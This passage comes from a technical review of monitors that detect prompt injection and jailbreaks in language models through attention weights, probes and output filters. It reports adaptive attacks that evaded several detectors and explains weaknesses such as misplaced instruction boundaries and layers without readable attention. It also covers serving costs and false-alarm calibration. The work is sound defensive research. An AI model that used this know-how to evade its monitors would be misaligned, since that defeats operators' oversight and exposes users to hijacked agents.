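The attacker changed only the text, and an unmodified model computed the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to the 2019 experiment, that no trained model had produced the replacement weights, therefore doesn't apply here.

The result is narrower in scope than the 2019 one. Attention Tracker uses only a few heads, so the planted text could have worked through the others. Jia and colleagues don't report what the other heads did, so the attacks may have left a trace that a detector that used more heads could have caught.

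### Attention-based detectors that did better

BASIS uses more heads. It has a presence classifier and a compromise classifier, which predicts whether the model will obey. Qin and colleagues tested BASIS against searches that targeted one classifier or the other. The attacker knew both scores and could change a suffix. One search method followed the model's gradients, and the other evolved fluent text. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, sentiment classification and one version of the instruction. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

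| Target of the search | Search method | Attacks that worked without a defence | Of these, blocked | Of these, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stock attacks) | None | 50 of 500 | 47 | 3 |
| Compromise classifier | Gradients | 45 of 50 | 33 | 12 |
| Compromise classifier | Evolution | 50 of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Presence classifier | Gradients | 50 of 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Presence classifier | Evolution | 49 of 50 | 49 | 0 |

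In the hardest condition, the share of working attacks that BASIS blocked fell from 94% to 73%, and 24% of all attacks both worked and got past it. BASIS blocked every working attack in the other three conditions, but each had only about 50 attacks, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

With this version of the instruction, stock attacks hijacked the model 10% of the time, and the attacks optimised by these searches did so at least 90% of the time. The optimised attacks were much worse at evading the classifiers, even though they had to fool only one of the two, since BASIS blocks an input only if both raise an alarm. Part of the reason may be that the search changed only a suffix. Attackers did much better against Attention Tracker on Open-Prompt-Injection once they could also rewrite the instruction.

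#### Tracing and deleting planted text

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested their tracing tool, AttnTrace, against an attacker who had full access to the model behind it and could search for text to add before or after the malicious passage. To make the attacker's task easier, they restricted the tool to one layer's attention weights. AttnTrace still identified the right passage for every successful attack. When the search aimed both to make the attack succeed and to evade the tool, 94 to 98% of attacks worked before that passage was removed. After removal, the model gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time, the same as without any attack.

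In this experiment, lowering attention seemed to weaken the attack. Without any optimisation, the attack worked in 90% of cases with added text at the start and 80% with added text at the end. When the search tried only to reduce attention to the malicious text, those rates fell to 28% and 62%. In an example where the search also tried to make the attack succeed, the malicious text still received at least three times the average attention that clean passages typically receive.

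Wang and colleagues also split an attack into four pieces and scattered them through a document. AttnTrace found 77 to 87% of the pieces on three datasets when it could return five passages. Current models resisted this attack well, so to test it the researchers had to leave out the user's instruction.

AttnTrace's task is easier than a trigger's because it starts from an output already known to be malicious and only ranks the passages. Even if an attacker halved the attention to a planted passage, that passage could still rank first. A trigger must detect whether anything is wrong, and the same reduction might move its score across the threshold and prevent an alert.

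PISanitizer, which deletes text that attracts a model's attention when the model is told to obey everything, also did well in tests by its developers. The developers tried six adaptive attacks on a question-answering dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. Four used hand-written tactics, such as repeating the planted text, and two used automated searches with access to the model's attention. The attacks worked 35 to 82% of the time without a defence and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer.

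### Robust detectors or weak searches?

A failed attack shows only that a particular search didn't find a weakness. After PISanitizer was published, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, along with a new attack. In this attack, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrites the planted text and revises it after each response from the defended system. The attacker has no access to the attention weights or the detector's internal scores. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against PISanitizer, compared with 4 to 11% for fixed attacks.

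The verdict probably changed because the two kinds of search explore different texts. The automated searches in the original tests added a string to an otherwise unchanged instruction. The newer attack can rewrite the whole message so that it looks like a natural part of the document. PIArena also uses more realistic goals, such as inserting a phishing link or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired. Those goals may be harder to detect in general, but fixed attacks had little success, which suggests that the goals account for little of the 86%. Rivalry can't explain the change either, since Runpeng Geng is the first author of both papers.

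This weakens the argument that PISanitizer puts attackers in a dilemma, in which a more compelling instruction attracts more attention and so is easier to detect. That trade-off may hold for blunt commands, but an attacker who finds text that influences the answer without reading as a command doesn't face it in the same way. PIArena identifies an extreme case, in which the user's task and the attacker's task are the same and the attack reduces to disinformation. If a user asks which supplier is cheapest and a planted passage gives a false price, the model can do what the user asked and still give the attacker's answer.

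The test of AttnTrace also had a weakness: the attacker tried to lower the average attention across all tokens in the malicious passage, but AttnTrace scores a passage by the few tokens that receive the most attention. An attacker could lower the average a lot without changing the attention to those few tokens. An attack that directly targeted AttnTrace's score would be a stronger test, though it might still fail.

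Short searches can mislead in the same way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round campaigns in which an automated attacker kept revising its prompts. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so they would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200 rounds.

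Jia and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on image classifiers, where many defences failed soon after publication because their developers hadn't tested them hard enough. Jia and colleagues ask developers to try their best to break their own detectors. Developers have little incentive to do that well, so evidence that a detector resists attack deserves more weight when it comes from an outside team.

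### Probes and other internal detectors

PIShield, the probe for planted instructions, has the best reported result against attackers with full access. Zou and colleagues let the attacker see the model, the activations and the probe, and change the entire planted instruction. On 100 attacks from each of four benchmarks, PIShield missed two attacks in one benchmark and none in the others. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's goals of controlling the model and avoiding detection conflict, because text that makes the model obey also becomes easier to detect.

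The result doesn't show that, because the paper gives no success rate for the optimised attacks. If few of them still hijacked the model, PIShield mostly caught attacks that would have failed anyway. The search also ran for only 100 rounds, compared with 500 in PISanitizer's tests. Jia and colleagues did measure both goals in their attack on Attention Tracker and found them compatible.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave jailbreak attackers full access to four other existing detectors that use internal signals, and the detectors failed badly. HSF is a probe on the last layer. HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusal, and SaP checks whether they stay within a region learned as safe. GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. The researchers set each threshold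 for a false-positive rate of about 5%.

| Detector | Adaptive jailbreaks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive jailbreaks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK (the paper's own detector) | 76% | 85% |

The same four detectors had caught between 38 and 83% of ordinary jailbreaks made with the same basic search method. So this weakness isn't specific to attention weights. Activations contain more information, but if a detector reduces them to one score, an attacker can optimize against that score just as directly.

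MTK checks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, using a reference set of benign and harmful prompts. Its score depends on the order of those neighbours, which doesn't change smoothly with the text, so an attacker can't follow gradients to lower it. Zhang and colleagues instead optimised three substitute targets that should lower the score. Making gradients unusable hinders attacks that rely on them but doesn't remove the detector's weaknesses. An attacker could still search without gradients by rewriting the prompt and observing the outcome, and the paper doesn't test MTK against this kind of attack.

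There was some evidence, however, of a trade-off between evading detection and jailbreaking the model. When one search optimized mostly for evasion, MTK caught only 29% of the attacks, but only 21% of them still worked as jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the attacks on Llama 2 both worked and escaped MTK, by multiplying the 72% that worked by the 24% that escaped. This assumes that undetected attacks work as often as detected ones, which may be wrong. If every undetected attack worked, as in the test of Attention Tracker, the true figure would be 24%.

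### Text classifiers and output filters

Text classifiers also lose accuracy when attackers can adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on tasks from AgentDojo, with Qwen3-4B as the agent. After each attempt, the attacker saw only the outcome and then revised the planted text. The defences that did best against fixed attacks, including the text classifier PIGuard, let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed.

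That attacker had much less access than the one who beat Attention Tracker, so the two results don't show which type of monitor is more robust. Jia and colleagues didn't run their adaptive attack on Prompt-Guard, the text classifier in their study, because it had already performed poorly on stock attacks.

The most encouraging result came from output filtering, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. In the campaigns of up to 500 rounds, attackers typed their prompts directly and tried to make commercial models disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed.

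However an attacker disguises a request, the attack succeeds only if the secret appears in the output, where the filter can check for it. Checking the output helps less when a successful attack produces ordinary-looking text, such as a supplier's new payment details. The zero leak rate is therefore much stronger evidence for filtering outputs for secrets than for using output classifiers against prompt injection in general. The attackers also had no access to the filter's internal workings.

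### Results by attacker access

The next table groups the results by what the attacker knew. "Responses only" means the attacker could observe the defended system but not its internal state or scores.

| Attacker's access | Monitor | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Attention Tracker | Jia and colleagues | Missed 66–100% |
| Full | PISanitizer | Its developers | At most 4% of attacks succeeded |
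| Full | AttnTrace | Wang and colleagues | Found the malicious passage every time |
| Full | PIShield | Zou and colleagues | Missed 0–2%; success of the attacks not reported |
| Full | Four jailbreak detectors | Zhang and colleagues | Missed 72–100% |
| Full, with substitute targets | MTK | Zhang and colleagues | Missed 15–24% in the main test |
| Scores, plus gradients in some tests | BASIS | Qin and colleagues | 24% of attacks succeeded in the worst condition, none in the others |
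| Responses only | PISanitizer | Geng and colleagues | 86% of attacks succeeded |
| Responses only | PIGuard and other defences | *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Up to 50% of attacks succeeded |
| Responses only | Output filtering | *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* | No leaks in 15,000 attacks |

Attackers with more access don't always do better in the table, because the searches they ran differ so much in quality. More access should still help, since anyone with full access can also run every search that needs less. PISanitizer did far better against its developers' attackers, who knew everything, than against a later attacker who saw only responses. An operator therefore can't treat resistance to a "white-box" attack, meaning one with full access, as proof of resistance to attackers with less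 access.

None of these tests cleanly isolates the case of an attacker who knows only the detector's scores. Qin and colleagues come closest, but they call their attacks white-box, and one of their two search methods uses the model's gradients. The missing case matters in practice because an operator who returns a suspicion score with every refusal gives outsiders this access. Even a plain refusal reveals a little information.

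Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks using feedback only on whether the model obeyed, not from any detector. Attention Tracker's high detection scores on the successful attacks therefore apply to attackers who don't know or don't care that someone is monitoring the model's attention. They don't measure how well it detects attackers who also try to keep the focus score high.

### Combining monitors

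If one monitor is easy to evade, an operator can add another that uses a different signal. The effect depends on how the operator combines the alarms. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of benign emails, and their errors are independent. The last column is based on 100,000 benign emails a day.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Benign emails flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
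| One monitor alone | 20% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Block if either raises an alarm | 4% | 1.99% | 1,990 |
| Block only if both raise an alarm | 36% | 0.01% | 10 |

Under the first combined rule, an attacker has to evade both monitors. Under the second, which BASIS follows, evading either one is enough.

A chain of monitors can have the same weakness. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a tool that locates planted text after a detector has flagged a document. If the detector misses the attack, the tool never runs. The paper therefore tests eight adaptive attacks on it and assumes that detection has already succeeded. Similarly, if an operator sends only flagged emails to a more capable check, that check can't catch attacks the detector missed, however good it is.

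Combining methods can help against attackers who don't adapt. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to select the three most influential passages from a long document, then ran another detector on only those passages. For the simplest attack, this raised Attention Tracker's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.95, cut its miss rate from 64% to 21%, and cut its false-positive rate from 13% to 6%. DataSentinel, which analyzes the text, had flagged every clean document without AttnTrace. With it, DataSentinel's false-positive rate was also 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. The benefit here comes from shortening the second detector's input rather than from combining two independent results.

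Another reason to try a combination is that Attention Tracker and PIShield made partly different errors in Gupta and Tembey's tests.

An informed attacker can undo that benefit by searching for text that evades both monitors at once. The table's assumption of independence then no longer holds, because the attacker chooses inputs that both monitors miss. How much harder the second monitor makes this search depends on whether the two signals come from different things the attack needs in order to succeed. An attention-based detector and a probe both depend on the internal state that one prompt produces in one model, so a single gradient search could target both. An output filter may be harder to evade in the same search, because the attacker can't remove the harmful content from the output without giving up the goal.

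None of the studies here tested attacks designed to evade several detectors at once. Zhang and colleagues attacked their detectors one at a time, and AttnTrace's tests with other detectors used attacks that weren't designed to evade the combination. A useful experiment would have one attacker search for attacks that evade Attention Tracker, PIShield and an output filter separately, then all three together, with the same effort and the same total false-positive rate. It would count only attacks whose instructions the model followed.

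## Measurements of cost and false alarms in serving systems

Most tests of attention-based detectors ran on research software that can store every attention weight. Companies that serve a model to many people use faster software that never stores the full set, so getting the weights takes extra memory or computing time. Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, so these companies also have to decide what an alarm does.

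### Why serving software never stores the weights

Each attention head computes one row of weights per token, so its weights for a prompt of *n* tokens fill an *n* × *n* table. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the table's size. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the tables for one layer with 32 heads at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000, and a model can have dozens of such layers.

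FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes the same output without storing the table by processing the text in blocks and keeping only running totals. In the earlier five-token invoice prompt, the exponentials were 7.39 and 2.72 for the instruction and 2.72, 1.00 and 1.00 for the data. If the instruction is the first block and the data the second, the running total is 10.11 after the first block and 14.83 after the second. FlashAttention also keeps a running total of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential, and divides it by 14.83 at the end. This gives the usual weighted average without holding all five weights in memory at once.

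To run Attention Tracker and AttnDA, Kawasaki and Lee switched to eager attention, a slower method that stores the tables. On a prompt of 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB. Their probe, which needs hidden states instead, used 2.2 GB. Running time hardly changed. The extra memory matters in a live service because the same GPU memory holds the keys and values of every conversation in progress, and a service with less of it free can handle fewer or shorter conversations at once.

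Nearly all of that memory holds attention weights the detectors never use, because both detectors need only the last token's row. In the small Qwen model with 336 heads, the full tables for 2,048 tokens contain about 1.4 billion weights, while the last rows contain about 690,000. Kawasaki and Lee note that computing only the last row would reduce the overhead, but leave this to future work.

### Recovering only the numbers a detector needs

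The software can compute an instruction's share of the attention without holding even one full row in memory. In the invoice example, it could keep a separate total for the instruction's tokens, 10.11, and divide it by 14.83 at the end to get 0.68. Volodichev and colleagues use this method to compute the share of attention that each token of a reply gives to the prompt, which Lookback Lens needs. The focus score is also a sum over a fixed range of tokens, so the method should work for it too, but they tested detectors for unsupported answers, not for prompt injection.

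How much extra work a detector causes depends on which numbers it needs.

| What the detector needs | Example | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The share of attention on a fixed range of tokens, or the entropy | Lookback Lens | A few more running totals |
| Single weights at known positions | The weight a token gives itself | A few recalculated scores per token |
| The total attention each token receives | Measures of attention sinks | Recalculating every score for the reply |
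| The whole table | The topological method for unsupported answers | Storing the table |

Volodichev and colleagues ran the calculations for five published detectors together, in every head and layer of Qwen3-8B. This added 16% to the model's processing time at 2,000 tokens, but only 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. The percentage falls partly because the extra work covers only the reply, while the model's own work also grows with the prompt. In one 7,200-token example, including a 785-token reply, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory. Storing the attention weights instead added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB.

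Reading attention is worth even a small overhead only if it adds information beyond the hidden states, which the model computes anyway. Volodichev and colleagues tested 12 combinations of benchmark and model, and adding attention features to a classifier significantly improved its F1 score in six and never significantly lowered it. With the smallest model, on questions about supplied documents, seven attention features raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637. They ran these classifiers on a separate small model that reads the finished answer, which an operator could do even when another company runs the main model. A separate model can be used to check whether a document supports an answer because that depends only on the two texts. The success of an injection depends on the model that receives it, so a different model's attention may be a poor guide to which attacks will work.

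#### Tools for vLLM

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that runs Attention Tracker inside vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The plugin saves the last token's query and the earlier tokens' keys, then recalculates the attention weights for selected heads. Its example settings for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B list 41 heads in layers 6 to 19, so a 2,048-token prompt requires about 84,000 weights.

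Ko and colleagues state that IBM's *vLLM Hook* plugin slows generation only slightly, but they give no figures. In measurements reported in its documentation, the time needed to capture the last token's hidden state didn't grow with the prompt's length. An attention-based detector also needs a key for every earlier token, so the amount of data it handles grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The plugin returns the saved states together with the model's output, so an operator who wants to stop a harmful action has to hold the output back until the detector's score is ready.

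Another plugin, glassbox, computes summaries of attention patterns during generation. A preview post from vLLM (2026), dated March, explains how it avoids the large table. Many of the summaries require only multiplying the table by a vector **v**. Before the softmax, the table is the product of the queries Q and the keys K, so

(QKᵀ)v = Q(Kᵀv)

The right-hand side avoids building the table, which would take 512 million multiplications for 2,000 tokens and vectors of length 128. The two smaller steps take about half a million. The softmax prevents this shortcut for the final weights, so glassbox processes those in blocks, as FlashAttention does.

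The post cites the Attention Tracker paper for Glassbox's "tracker" features, which are off by default. These features measure how symmetric the attention table is, whereas Attention Tracker measures how much attention the instruction receives, so a good result for Attention Tracker is not evidence for them. In the example settings, Glassbox takes a reading every 32 generated tokens, so an agent could finish writing a short command to another program before the next reading.

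The developers left two questions for later posts: how much overhead the plugin adds and how well its features predict failures. They were also still deciding how a reading should lead to action, such as stopping a request or sending it elsewhere. vLLM's blog index in June 2026 doesn't include the post, so the design may have changed since.

#### The cost of monitoring activations

Activations are easier to get than attention weights. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Fynn Schmitt-Ulms) describes built-in support for exporting hidden states, which vLLM has had since version 0.18. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a more general tool that copies internal states to the host computer while the model runs. It can export hidden states, queries and keys, but not attention weights, because FlashAttention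 never writes them to memory. Exporting queries and keys slightly changed the output of a small Qwen model at its usual numerical precision, while exporting hidden states left the output identical.

The speed of the link between the GPU and the host also limits DMI-Lib. If the model produces data faster than the link can carry it, the operator must either slow the model down or skip some requests. Skipping requests is fine when collecting research statistics, but it means a safety monitor leaves those requests unchecked.

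In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) tested how many activation-based monitors one server can run. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each activation vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each monitor is a short logical rule over those features, such as "feature 1 or feature 2, but not feature 3". With 1,000 monitors running in vLLM, the server kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput and 99.8% of its memory for conversations.

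These monitors classified 80.5% of cases correctly on average across 24 tasks, and Spanioli and David found that ordinary activation probes were more accurate. The throughput figure therefore shows that monitoring many features can take little compute, but it does not show that an operator could rely on a thousand alarms.

The next table also includes Gao's (2026) measurement of a single probe layer, reported in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The models, hardware and tasks differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little.

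| What the monitor uses | Study | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attention weights | Kawasaki and Lee | 7.9 GB more memory at 2,048 tokens |
| Attention summaries computed on the fly | Volodichev and colleagues | 16% more time at 2,000 tokens, 1.4% at 35,000 |
| Attention weights recalculated in vLLM | Ko and colleagues | "Small", with no figure |
| Activations from one layer | Gao | No measurable delay for one request, 0.067% for a batch of eight |
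| Many internal states exported to the host | Yu and colleagues | 0.4–6.8% in batch processing, about 6% in a live service |
| Features for 1,000 monitors | Spanioli and David | 2–3% less throughput |

Most of the large memory overhead therefore comes from research software. A well-written attention-based detector could probably run with an overhead many services would accept, but probes already do so with less engineering.

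### Boundaries and readable layers

Computing a focus score also requires identifying exactly which tokens belong to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public Attention Tracker code misplaced the instruction's boundaries for some models because of a token-counting error.

In the five-token example, misplacing the boundary by one token can hide the attack. With the correct boundary, the instruction "Summarise this" receives 0.68 of the attention in the harmless prompt and 0.25 in the attacked one. If the software counts one token too many, the instruction also includes "invoice" in the harmless prompt and "change" in the attacked one, and the shares rise to 0.87 and 0.75. The attacked prompt's share is then higher than the harmless prompt's share with the correct boundary, and a threshold of 0.50 misses the attack. An error of one token matters less in a long instruction, unless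 the wrongly counted token is an attention sink.

Gupta and Tembey gave every prompt in their test an explicit task and a separate block of external content, so Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.949 on successful attacks applies to prompts with known boundaries. They note that the boundary may be less clear in a real agent's history. A real agent's prompt can contain a system message, several user requests, earlier replies and the output of many tools.

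The detector also has to be set up again for each model. Ko and colleagues describe their settings files as specific to one model and one task, because the useful heads are in different places. When a company updates its assistant's model, it must choose the heads and the threshold again before it can rely on the alarm.

#### Hybrid and sparse attention

In some recent hybrid models, many layers use linear attention or a similar method, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. These layers don't assign a separate weight to each earlier token, so a focus score, which adds up such weights, can't be computed for them.

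Qwen3.6-35B, one of the two models that Gupta and Tembey tested, is a hybrid with full attention in only every fourth layer, ten in all. They had to use eager attention to get the attention weights. Attention Tracker still detected successful attacks on this model better than the other four methods, so ten readable layers were enough in that test. However, the attackers knew nothing about the detector. An informed attacker could look for text that influences the model mainly through the layers without attention weights.

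Sparse attention still computes attention weights, but only for some of the earlier tokens. vLLM's blog index lists support for sparse attention in models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, including a MiniMax model designed for million-token prompts. In such models, a selection step determines which tokens a head can attend to.

This could make a focus score better or worse. In the earlier dilution example, 20 instruction tokens each scored 3 points higher than the 2,000 data tokens and together received 0.17 of the attention. If the model kept all 20 but only 180 of the data tokens, the instruction's share would rise to 402 / (402 + 180) = 0.69, and the long document would no longer look like an attack. But if the selection step dropped the instruction, its share would be zero even in a harmless prompt. Gupta and Tembey's result on a hybrid model doesn't show which effect is larger, because the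 selection step is a different mechanism.

### When one request in a thousand is an attack

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks, as in the earlier email example. Its detector catches 87% of attacks and flags 10% of benign requests. These were Attention Tracker's rates for one type of attack in Google DeepMind's test on Gemma-2-9B, although the 10% was the worst rate for any single benign email. The detector would raise 87 true alarms and 9,990 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

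The next table keeps the detection rate at 87% and lowers only the false-positive rate. This is optimistic, since a stricter threshold would usually also miss more attacks.

| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 87 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 100 | 47% |

If people reviewed every alarm at the 10% rate and spent two minutes on each, they would need about 336 hours a day.

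Suppose instead that an alarm only triggers a slower check, that this check catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the benign requests it receives, and that its errors are independent of the detector's.

| Arrangement | Requests sent to the costly check | Attacks blocked, out of 100 | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based detector alone | 0 | 87 | 9,990 |
| Costly check on every request | 100,000 | 90 | 999 |
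| Detector first, then the costly check | 10,077 | 78 | 100 |

If the second check needs 100 times as much computation as the detector, the combination uses about 11% as much computation as running the second check on every request. It also blocks far fewer benign requests, but it misses 12 more attacks a day than the second check alone. The operator can catch some of those attacks by lowering the detector's threshold and running more second checks.

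It is optimistic to assume that the two monitors' false alarms are independent, because a benign email full of commands may trigger both. If the second monitor flagged 5% instead of 1% of the benign requests that reach it, the service would block about 500 benign requests a day.

### Turning scores into alarms

An operator also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents to complete a task, and the monitor flags 5% of benign documents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is

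1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

Gao uses this calculation to argue that researchers should measure false alarms per task or conversation, because that is what a false alarm interrupts. The same calculation applies when several monitors check one request. If 20 independent monitors each flag 1% of benign requests and any one monitor can stop the assistant, together they will stop about 18% of benign requests.

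The operator then needs enough benign examples to set the threshold. Suppose the threshold equals the highest score among *m* benign examples. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold were above a target α, the chance that none of the *m* examples would have scored higher is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the operator needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Independent benign examples needed |
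|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and a threshold set this way may still miss most attacks. The examples also have to be independent, so 3,000 near-identical invoices from one supplier would not be enough. InjecAgent's 16 benign inputs are too few to guarantee even a 10% false alarm rate by this method.

Gao applied stricter rules of this kind to activation monitors in four settings. In the first two rows of the table, the monitor combined activations with information from the text. In the other rows, it used activations alone.

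| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected with a 5% false-alarm limit | Detected with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injection (last token) | 0.803 | 5% | 53% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injection (average over tokens) | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

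In the injection test, the monitor with the higher AUROC was much worse as an alarm. Part of the gap arises because the 0.922 is for single runs while the 0.803 is for whole cases. Gao let a Qwen2.5-7B agent attempt each AgentDojo case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor. This is a harsher test than a single attempt, and it had only 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection. The browser test had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao's procedure did not set one.

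Even a properly calibrated threshold can fail on new cases. In the injection test, the last-token monitor's threshold was supposed to allow at most 10% false alarms but produced 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The text-based monitor had the same 10% limit in that test and produced 20%. At the 5% limit, it raised false alarms on only 2.7% of all harmless cases, but on 14% of those in the workplace-chat tasks. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss that most of the interruptions fell on one group of users.

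Training a monitor for the low false-alarm rates it will need in use can help. When Gao trained a refusal predictor this way, the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This only hints that choosing the monitor with the best AUROC can be a mistake, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse.

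A monitor can also check a reply as the model writes it and raise an alarm as soon as a score crosses a threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested this rule with scores from a separate model. They set the threshold by risk control, which uses held-out examples to keep a chosen error rate below a limit. On mathematical reasoning and deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe replies, the rule was competitive with more complicated methods that apply statistical tests to the evidence as it accumulates.

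Neither study used attention weights, but their procedures require only a score, so an operator could apply them to Attention Tracker or AttnDA without changing either detector.

### What companies have disclosed

Spanioli and David cite work at Google and Anthropic on using probes to detect misuse and jailbreaks in publicly deployed systems. That work includes the Gemini probes that Google DeepMind tested on very long prompts.

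Public work on attention weights consists of tools and experiments. IBM's plugin includes Attention Tracker as one of its demonstrations, glassbox began as a way to collect signals that later software might act on, and Google DeepMind tested Attention Tracker on an open model while working on Gemini's defences. None of these sources reports how often an attention-based alarm fires on live traffic or how many of those alarms are false.
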